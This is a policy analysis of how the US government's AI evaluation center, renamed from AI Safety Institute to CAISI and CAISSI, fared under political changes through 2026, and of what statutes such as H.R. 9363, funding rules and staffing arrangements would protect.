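# How government AI expertise could be protected from changes of political power

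## What can a change of power do to a government's AI experts?

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, usually without the power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and other countries followed. Some of these bodies have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names, as Britain's AI Security Institute did. The American one is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

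The case for such an office is that without one, a developer knows far more than any government about what its newest model can do. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An office with its own technical capacity (people, tools, computing power, access to models and accumulated knowledge) can test a system and form its own view. But most of these offices depend on the goodwill of whoever governs. Proposals to change that include a statute, protected funding and staff, a head with a fixed term, placement in a national laboratory, a security mandate that both parties support, and a channel for reporting findings without going through the executive. These are all forms of insulation, meaning legal, financial or organisational arrangements that make an office harder for current office-holders to change or control. Whether their benefits outweigh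 their drawbacks depends on what they would have to protect against.

### What such an office does, and why it is slow to rebuild

The US center receives models from developers before release and checks them for dangerous uses. According to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, a Reuters report from July 2026, its scientists and engineers work with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. They focus on risks such as adversaries using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or corrupting American models' training data. The companies take part voluntarily. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in the summer of 2026, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. Its influence comes from its knowledge, and it could easily lose the means of getting that knowledge.

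Government AI experts are already scarce. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government finds it hard to recruit anyone, especially testing experts, who could easily earn more at a company. His answer, reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, was an organisation that attracts talented people for "tours of duty". That may well be the realistic option, but an office that relies on short stays must keep hiring replacements, so one bad year for recruitment can leave it severely short of staff even if nobody is dismissed.

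Tests of AI models take months to build and can be out of date by the time they are first used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", a test from Britain's AI Security Institute that simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it. An office that stopped building tests for a year would therefore be left with tests too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and would need many months to replace them.

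Some of the center's work also requires a security clearance, which lets officials see classified information. The center's own evaluations are unclassified, but its job also includes developing tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and knowledge of what hostile states are attempting is mostly secret. The government grants a clearance only after a background investigation, so a new hire without one cannot do this part of the work right away.

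Trust probably takes the longest to rebuild. Developers hand over unreleased products, which are among their most valuable secrets, to people they have come to know. OpenAI and Anthropic have had relationships with the center since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a neighbouring agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, is an example of how trust can be lost. It has been through two years of layoffs, resignations, programme freezes and political attacks. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reported in November 2026 that many of CISA's longtime partners no longer trust it for guidance or assistance, and that its next director would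 face the difficult task of rebuilding its capacity. All this happened even though Congress had created CISA by statute in 2018.

### Laws, orders, money and staff

A statute is a law that Congress passes and that only Congress can repeal or amend. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It takes effect on signature but cannot override a statute, and a later president (or the same one) can revoke it just as fast. In September 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. He could not change the definition in the law by himself. According to the order's text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he gave the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in the United States Code, and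 asked officials to draft legislation for a new definition.

Congress also funds programs in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates an office or program and may cap its funding, but doesn't provide any money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, normally for one year. H.R. 9363, the bill to write the center into law, would authorize $20 million a year, while the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as FedScoop reported. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the additional money.

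Career staff are civil servants who are hired through regular procedures and normally stay when the administration changes. The president or a department head selects political appointees, who normally leave with the administration that chose them. Career staff and experts on temporary contracts have most of the technical knowledge, and appointees make most of the decisions.

By the summer of 2026, no statute established the center or set its name, tasks, director's term or right to publish, so nearly everything in the chronology below happened without a vote in Congress.

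### Seven ways to change an office

People in power who dislike an office, or who simply want it to serve some other purpose, have at least these means:

- They can abolish or rename it. Where no statute stands behind the office, an announcement is enough.
- They can rewrite its mission, so that the same staff work on different questions or for a different audience.
- They can remove its head, or leave the post empty.
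- They can cut its money, or hold the sum steady while the work grows.
- They can lose its staff, by dismissal or by making the place one that good people leave.
- They can stop its publications, which leaves the research going but keeps it from Congress, the public and other scientists.
- They can bypass it in decisions. The office keeps its name, budget and experts, and the people who decide do without its advice.

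These differ in how hard they are to see and to undo. A new secretary can restore a name quickly, but a team of specialists that has scattered to private companies may never return. Abolition attracts press coverage and gives opponents something to vote against. Bypassing may leave no document, which makes it the hardest to prove and to forbid by law.

### The US center from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration established the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under the president's executive order on AI. Its original tasks were to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium on responsible development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within his first week back in office, but the institute continued. The order had set the policy, but the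 institute belonged to NIST, so closing or changing it required a separate decision by the Commerce Department.

That decision came on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the office but changed its name and mission, using only a press release. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He said CAISI would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate both American and adversary systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological divergence from the old institute, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the primary role to be more or less the same. The task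 list supports FedScoop on the technical work, since it keeps the evaluation of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The main new task was to defend American companies against foreign regulators, which fits poorly with testing those companies' products.

The center's most turbulent months began in April 2026, when the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days as director. Several outlets report this, but the reason is less certain. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted once it realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. Some officials in the Wall Street Journal story attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company. The timing is consistent with that explanation. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively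 blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. But none of these reports quotes a named official giving that reason. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over about a week later.

In May the center announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and the announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. Unnamed people in the Journal story, which Hindustan Times carried, said White House officials had ordered it taken down until they completed a new executive order. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, because Reuters still described the center as testing Microsoft's and xAI's models in July.

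In June, after Trump had signed the new order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's sources for this are also unnamed. There is better evidence that publication stopped. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the center was no longer publishing its research. The pause that officials had tied to carrying out the order was therefore still in place five months later.

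NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported in July that the center had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes the model as new on 17 June, after the first reports of the halt. If NDTV is right, the center published at least one assessment after the instruction. The halt may have taken some weeks to become complete, or it may not have covered work on Chinese systems, but the published accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

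The clearest case of bypassing also dates from June. Straight Arrow News reported that the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic close its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign users. The center is part of that department. Transformer reported that Fall was briefed on the models' capabilities and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Transformer found the center just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

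Outsiders can't easily measure the center's influence, and it still had some role. Tportal's *Trumpov glavni dužnosnik za sigurnost AI-a odlazi nakon samo tri mjeseca*, a Croatian report relaying Politico, says Fall joined the later talks with Anthropic about restoring access. But public documents lend some support to Transformer's account. A White House national-security memo from the time of the June order mentions security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across agencies, and NDTV noted that the center was not among the participants. The Commerce Department was, so this omission is weaker evidence than the memo.

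Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. A department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters but gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites a department official who indicated that everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. If so, his departure was less disruptive than it looked, but after Burns the center never had a head whom anyone expected to stay. The NIST director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. tportal reported that a permanent successor would follow within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

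The center became CAISSI in the autumn, in line with the September order on "Super Intelligence". Trump also announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards in the force's remit, and the center already had staff working on all three. Some officials had been upset in June for a similar reason, because they thought the earlier executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Such duplication bypasses the older office without anyone having to overrule it, if the newer one is closer to the president.

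The Information, citing a White House official, reported that three unnamed senior officials of the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary that CNA carried on 12 October. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited the two six months earlier to co-manage the center, which would be about when Burns was removed. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

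The newest substantial report on the center, published by the Associated Press on 8 November, gives a somewhat different account from different sources. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked officials of the center to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. The unnamed serving and former officials behind the two accounts agree that the center is moving closer to the White House, but it remains unclear whether the three officials have moved or whether the arrangement is in writing. Critics cited by ABC News fear that it will let the executive alter or mute findings, though others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money.

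### One presidency, and what came through it

The change of party explains what happened from January to June 2025, but very little after that. From April 2026 on, the administration was overturning its own arrangements. It forced out a director within days of his appointment, took down an announcement the center had just made, and silenced an office that it had renamed and told to lead evaluations. The pressures behind this were a quarrel with one company, a contest between the cyber director's allies and other officials, and alarm at what the newest models could do in cyberattacks. None of these depended on a change of party, and the next administration will have its own quarrels and alarms, whichever party leads it. Protections meant only to carry the center through an inauguration would not have covered the removal of Burns, the halt to publication, the bypassing of the center, or the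 pull towards the White House.

After the recent election, Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They will then control hearings and write the first drafts of spending bills, while the president will still be in charge of the department that runs the center.

Much of the center survived. It stayed within NIST, and its appropriation was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. The Journal's sources said in June that the center was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, and two people familiar with its role told Transformer much the same. Paul Christiano, who once led the work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety, and Transformer described its staff as widely thought to be some of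 the strongest technical talent in Washington. Those accounts date from before Fall's resignation. The Associated Press has since mentioned departures without saying how many people left or who they were, so it is unclear how much of that talent remained by November.

The pattern looks more like an effort to control the center than to destroy it. Kratsios, one of the two White House officials reportedly co-managing it, told Congress in July that it could use more resources. But the center lost its public voice, stable leadership and much of its influence over decisions. Outsiders can't easily judge how good its work still is. Transformer found one piece of public evidence. The documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's institute and none by the American center. The center may have found little,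 or it may have found things that nobody was free to publish.

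## What would writing the institute into law protect?

The Commerce Department created the US center without a vote in Congress, and a commerce secretary could close it the same way. Several members of Congress want to change that. The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it without a dissenting vote in June 2026. It would establish the center in law, place it within NIST and list its duties. But it would have prevented very little of what officials did to the center in 2025 and 2026.

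### What a statute changes

If a law established the center, a secretary who wanted to close it would need both chambers of Congress to repeal that law. Repeal takes public votes, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a minority of senators could block it. The president couldn't close the center by executive order either.

A statute can also turn tasks into duties by using the word "shall". A director who "shall" evaluate models breaks the law by stopping, but if the statute uses "may" for publishing the results, he can stop publishing whenever he or his superiors choose. At present, officials can drop any of the center's tasks without having to explain why.

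Committees already question officials about the center, but without a statute they can only argue that a decision was unwise. If the law listed duties, committees could ask the secretary under oath why the department wasn't carrying them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could compare the center's work with those duties.

Courts would probably add little protection. Someone who sues a federal agency normally has to show a concrete injury of their own, and an evaluation that never took place harms the public in general. Enforcement would therefore fall mostly to Congress, which can embarrass officials or withhold money. An administration that accepts the embarrassment can still severely weaken an office it can't close, as happened at CISA even though it was established by statute.

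The alternative to a statute is an order like the one Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of Washington policy, describes the order's main provision as a voluntary framework, under which developers may give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The government will write classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of models.

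The advantage of such an order is speed. This one gave several agencies 30 days to start improving their cyber defenses, while H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor five months after its introduction. But if Trump or a successor revoked the framework, no agency would have to continue it. If H.R. 9363 were law, the government would have to keep open a process for testing agreements, whatever the president thought of it. Companies take part voluntarily under both the order and the bill, though, so neither could stop a developer from withdrawing.

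### What H.R. 9363 contains

Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). A week later, the committee approved the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the bill's text, along with three further amendments. Most of the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) survived, but some of the changes matter for the center's independence.

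The first clause would require the commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary who heads NIST, to establish the center within that agency no later than 60 days after enactment. The secretary could also study whether to make the center a separate agency of the department, and would have to send any such study to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The June draft allowed the study to recommend additional authority for the center. The committee's version allows it to recommend any change, including taking authority away.

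The duties are broad. The director must:

- evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as tampering with a model, copying it, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards;
- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers outside adversary countries, under which the center can run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- evaluate both American and adversary systems, and compare their progress;
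- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and assess whether companies adopt them.

The committee removed a duty to publish standards and best practices and a requirement to consult AI developers before doing so. According to the House Science Committee's *Opening Statement*, a summary of the session, amendments also added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and trends in autonomous AI research and development.

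Much of this depends on the definition of "covered artificial intelligence system", which determines which systems the testing agreements and most of the evaluations apply to. Under the draft, the NIST leadership and the center's director would have written the definition. The committee's version requires them to coordinate it with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA. Those officials may well improve the definition, but they could also delay or narrow it. A narrower definition would shrink the center's mandatory work without anybody breaking the law, though the director could still evaluate any other AI system he considers relevant.

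The secretary appoints a director within three months, again through the under secretary, and must make sure the person has suitable experience. The clause on the director sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so a secretary could remove the director on the first day without needing a reason.

The director would gain a seat in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and could send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. That would let the director bypass an obstructive commerce secretary but not the president, since both bodies are part of the White House.

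The center would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Information that a company gives it would be exempt from public-records requests, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate that company's related activity. The secretary would report to the two committees every year on the center's budget, its goals, its staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that affect national security. The entire section would expire five years after enactment.

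### What it would have changed from 2025 to 2026

We can see what H.R. 9363 would protect by supposing it had already been law in January 2025 and checking its clauses against each of the main events in the center's history since then.

| Event | Effect of H.R. 9363 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes the Biden order on AI (January 2025) | Untouched, but harmless | The center would have rested on the statute |
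| Lutnick changes the name and mission (June 2025) | Name: forbidden. Mission: harder | Congress would have fixed the name and the minimum duties, but the secretary could still have added tasks |
| White House forces out Collin Burns (April 2026) | Untouched | The director has no term and no protection from dismissal |
| Announcement of testing agreements disappears (May 2026) | Untouched | The center must offer agreements, but need not announce them |
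| Officials halt the publication of evaluations (June 2026) | Untouched | Publication is optional |
| Commerce restricts Anthropic's models, with the center apparently on the margins (June 2026) | Slightly harder | The director has a seat in interagency processes, but nobody has to follow his advice |
| Gold Eagle, the White House program on software vulnerabilities, starts without the center (July 2026) | Probably harder | The director could have claimed a seat if the program counts as AI policy |
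| The director's post stays vacant (from July 2026) | Untouched | The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
| The center becomes CAISSI (autumn 2026) | Forbidden as a formal change | Only Congress could change the legal name |
| Trump creates a Super Intelligence Force with overlapping work (autumn 2026) | Untouched | The president can still set up other groups |
| White House officials reportedly begin to manage the center (autumn 2026) | Mostly untouched | The center must stay in NIST, but its staff can take direction from elsewhere |

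Even the two entries on names protect less than they seem to. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes an amendment that would rename the Defense Department the Department of War. The administration was already using that title, including on signs, while the old name was still the legal one. An administration could likewise use a different name for the center without changing the law.

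The bill would have made it harder for Lutnick to change the center's mission. He kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the bill would have required. He also added the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation, which isn't on the bill's list of tasks. But the list includes support for American leadership in AI and any other action that the director considers necessary for the center's activities, and a department lawyer could have argued that this wording covered the new task.

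The seat in interagency processes is the bill's most useful protection against the center being bypassed, but also the hardest to enforce. It would have helped most with Gold Eagle, a formal program with a list of participating agencies, because the center could have cited the clause to ask for a place. It would have helped less with the decision on Anthropic's models, because the presidential advisers who reportedly fought over it could have invited the director to one meeting and settled the matter at another.

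The bill would also have done little to limit the White House's pull on the center. A president would have needed Congress to move the center there formally. But the arrangement that former officials described to the Associated Press was informal, and the bill doesn't forbid the center's officials from reporting to a White House office. The bill's channel to the National Security Council might even have made such reporting look normal.

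The bill protects most firmly against abolition, removal from NIST and an end to testing, none of which happened. The center survived the change of power in 2025 because Lutnick chose to keep it, and the next secretary may choose differently, so the protection still has value. But the bill is not a remedy for what happened to Burns or for the halt to publication, so neither is a good reason to support it.

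### One inauguration in five years

If the president signed H.R. 9363 in December 2026, the law would expire in December 2031. It would be in force at the January 2029 inauguration, when Trump's term ends, but not at the one in January 2033. The statute would bind the president who takes office in 2029 for almost three years. After that, the president could end it by vetoing a renewal, and it would also lapse if Congress failed to pass one.

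| Change of president | In force if signed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | Yes, with almost three years left |
| January 2033 | No, expired 13 months earlier |

After the law expired, the center could continue as it does now, for as long as the secretary wanted it. The bill authorizes funding through fiscal 2032, which ends nine months after the law would expire, so its drafters may not have thought of December 2031 as the end of the office. A seven-year limit would cover both the 2029 and 2033 inaugurations. A five-year law would also cover both if its signing were delayed until February 2028, because it would then last until February 2033.

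There is a reasonable case for a sunset clause, because a list of threats written in 2026 may be outdated by 2031 and an expiry date would force Congress to review it. But it would also let opponents end the statute without winning a vote. Congress could avoid that risk and still get a review by requiring a report in the fifth year and leaving the law in force.

### The rival bills

The main Senate bill is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. It would also place the center within NIST, but with a different mission, which is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The center's functions would include security testing, detecting synthetic images, listing occupations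 that need training, fighting fraud, and assessing AI systems using public information or whatever companies volunteer. Because the center would have so many functions, an administration that disliked the testing could deprive it of resources and still point to plenty of other work that the law requires.

Obernolte has also worked on a much larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 102 of the discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the center but does not place it in NIST. The center would have to work with NIST's laboratories, but a secretary could put it elsewhere in the department. That could bring it closer to people who make decisions, but it could also lose the benefit of NIST's long practice of keeping measurement apart from politics.

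The draft would also give the center legal functions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire independent auditors, and the center would license those auditors and receive their reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to the center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. These functions might protect the center better than anything in H.R. 9363. If an administration neglected the center, companies would be unable to get the audits the law required, so they would have reason to want it staffed and working. But the power to license auditors would also make the center more worth controlling, and the draft lets the secretary choose its director.

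The draft would also include preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. For three years, the draft would suspend state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If the center's statute is part of the same bill, lawmakers who don't object to the center may still vote against the bill.

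In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the secretary would appoint, in charge of licensing auditors. The June draft gave that job to the center's director. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363, the center would be written into law, but the under secretary would hold the licensing power. The center's role in licensing would then depend largely on whether the under secretary used its experts or hired others.

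Another bill, H.R. 8516, appears to be the American Leadership in AI Act by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The first subtitle in the table of contents published by the U.S. Congress covers the center and falls under a title on standards, testing and evaluations. So this bill, like the Senate bill, would write the center into law as part of a larger package.

Some lawmakers would rather build up another agency. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations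 before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the tests that matter most for a release would move to the NSA, even if another law protected the center's existence.

### Continuity, standards and the risk of a weak law

Obernolte argues that a statute would provide continuity. At a House hearing early in 2026, he said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He wanted something with a long-term mission, and argued that the center's evaluations give existing regulators the tools they need in their own sectors. The 2025 transition partly supports him, since the center kept its testing work under a new name, but it did so without a statute, which weakens his argument. A law that expires after five years is also poorly suited to a long-term mission.

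Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified at the same hearing and agreed that codifying the center was an important part of the administration's agenda. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as wanting it to focus on "what NIST is really good at", which to him is standards. That is close to the mission in the Senate bill. H.R. 9363 instead makes evaluation the director's main duty and gives standards a supporting role, and the committee struck out the duty to publish them. So the White House's support for codifying the center doesn't mean it supports H.R. 9363. Even if it lasted for decades, a statute confined to standards could leave the government unable to test a frontier model itself.

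A more serious objection is that a weak statute locks in a weak office. Congress may not revisit a subject for years after legislating on it, and officials can treat the duties in the law as the most they have to do. The committee knew that the bill was weak. Obernolte himself called its funding "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it and to lift a cap on expert hires, then withdrew both. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored more money but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported.

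Gottheimer also argues that voluntary testing can't substitute for national-security oversight, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. H.R. 9363 would put the voluntary approach into law. Congress could make testing mandatory later, but the bill's ban on regulatory use of company information could interfere with that. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the evidence came from a voluntary test at the center, the developer's lawyers could argue that the secretary wasn't allowed to use it. They might lose, since a test result is arguably the center's own information and not the company's, but the government would be arguing the point during an emergency.

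The objection is right about that clause, which Congress should narrow before passing the bill. It is weaker as an argument against any modest statute. The center has neither regulatory power nor a guaranteed budget now, so a bill without protections would take nothing away from it. Later amendments could also build on the statute. The main danger is that members of Congress might pass the bill, believe they had secured the center, and lose interest in adding the protections it lacks.

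### Where the bills stand

In 2024, the four senators behind S. 3952 sponsored an earlier version of it, and Obernolte sponsored a House bill for a similar center at NIST, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Committees in both chambers approved their bills. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee* reports that the House committee approved nine AI bills in a single session. But neither of the center bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the institute had no statute to protect it when Trump took office 17 days later.

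H.R. 9363 is now in much the same position. The science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, lists no action after that date. H.R. 9363 has five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Young introduced it. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties.

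The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire. Obernolte still hopes to pass this summer's AI legislation before that date, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November. The article describes a bill that would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures match the Great American AI Act draft, not H.R. 9363, so Obernolte seems to be aiming for the larger package, which has more opponents.

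A bill with so little time usually has to be attached to one that Congress must pass. The annual defense policy bill and a government funding bill were both still pending after Thanksgiving, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026). Government funding runs out on 11 December. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, was part of an earlier defense policy bill.

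The House passed its version of this year's defense bill in July by 219 votes to 206, a week after a Senate vote to begin debate failed. The AI provision that attracted notice in the House version was a program for reporting incidents within the Defense Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House, to add limits on chip exports to the final text. It mentions no such push for the center, but negotiators often add provisions late, so the center could still be included.

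If H.R. 9363 dies, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and win another committee vote in a Congress with Democratic majorities. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Obernolte will be in the minority, and Trahan, who is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without him.

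The new majority may also want more than a voluntary testing office. Cantwell, a sponsor of S. 3952, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that she has called for enforceable standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. He might be more likely to sign a short bill on the center alone, because Kratsios has already endorsed the idea. Democrats would then have to decide whether to pass it separately or hold it back to help pass the rules they want more.

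## How could its money and staff outlast one administration?

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, Congress could appropriate far less for the center each year than the $20 million the bill would authorize. A commerce secretary who had to keep the center open could still let its experts leave without replacing them.

### What the center can afford

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend $2 million on the center and still follow the instruction. Changing "up to" to "no less than" is probably the simplest way for Congress to make the center's funding safer, and it would need no new money.

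The center also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The General Services Administration's July 2024 notice, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, described the money as an investment in evaluation tools, model testing and research. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a one-time grant in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* and said Congress had turned down her and Obernolte's request for another $10 million in regular funding. Transformer describes the money as a loan split across two years, which brings the center's budget for 2026 to about $15 million.

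If the award is a loan, repaying it would take a full year's appropriation. According to the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, offered and withdrew an amendment to H.R. 9363 on the "reimbursement of loans", so she evidently thought repayment could be a problem. The center also can't count on a second award. FedScoop reported that in mid-2026 the fund had only $200 million left for the whole government, unless Congress reauthorized it.

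To see what these amounts buy, suppose 30% of the budget goes to computing and each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Employees it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation, if NIST spends all of it | 23 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the modernization money | 35 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 47 |
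| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 233 |

When the modernization money runs out, the center would be able to afford about a third fewer staff, even if no one voted to cut its budget.

These estimates may be generous. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal for a much larger center, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, budgets $67 million to $155 million a year for 80 to 150 technical staff. That is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, because the budget also has to cover computing, security and support staff. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 10 to 12 technical experts. The proposal adds $155 million to $275 million in setup costs, including a facility secure enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a developer's model. Even the draft act's $100 million wouldn't cover the low end of those setup costs in the first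 year.

Obernolte told Kratsios in July that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. His bill authorizes $20 million because, according to Transformer, that was the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and a House procedural rule stops bills from exceeding it. Transformer's two sources said the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But Obernolte did offer an amendment for $100 million, and Roll Call quotes him as saying he withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The ceiling may still have mattered, given the chairman's worry about the bill's progress.

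Comparisons put the budget of Britain's institute at six to ten times the center's. The range comes mainly from different ways of counting the American money.

| Source | US budget | British budget compared with it | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, summer 2026 | About $15 million, with modernization money | Almost 6 times | About $90 million |
| Associated Press, carried by ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million, appropriation only | About 8 times | About $80 million |
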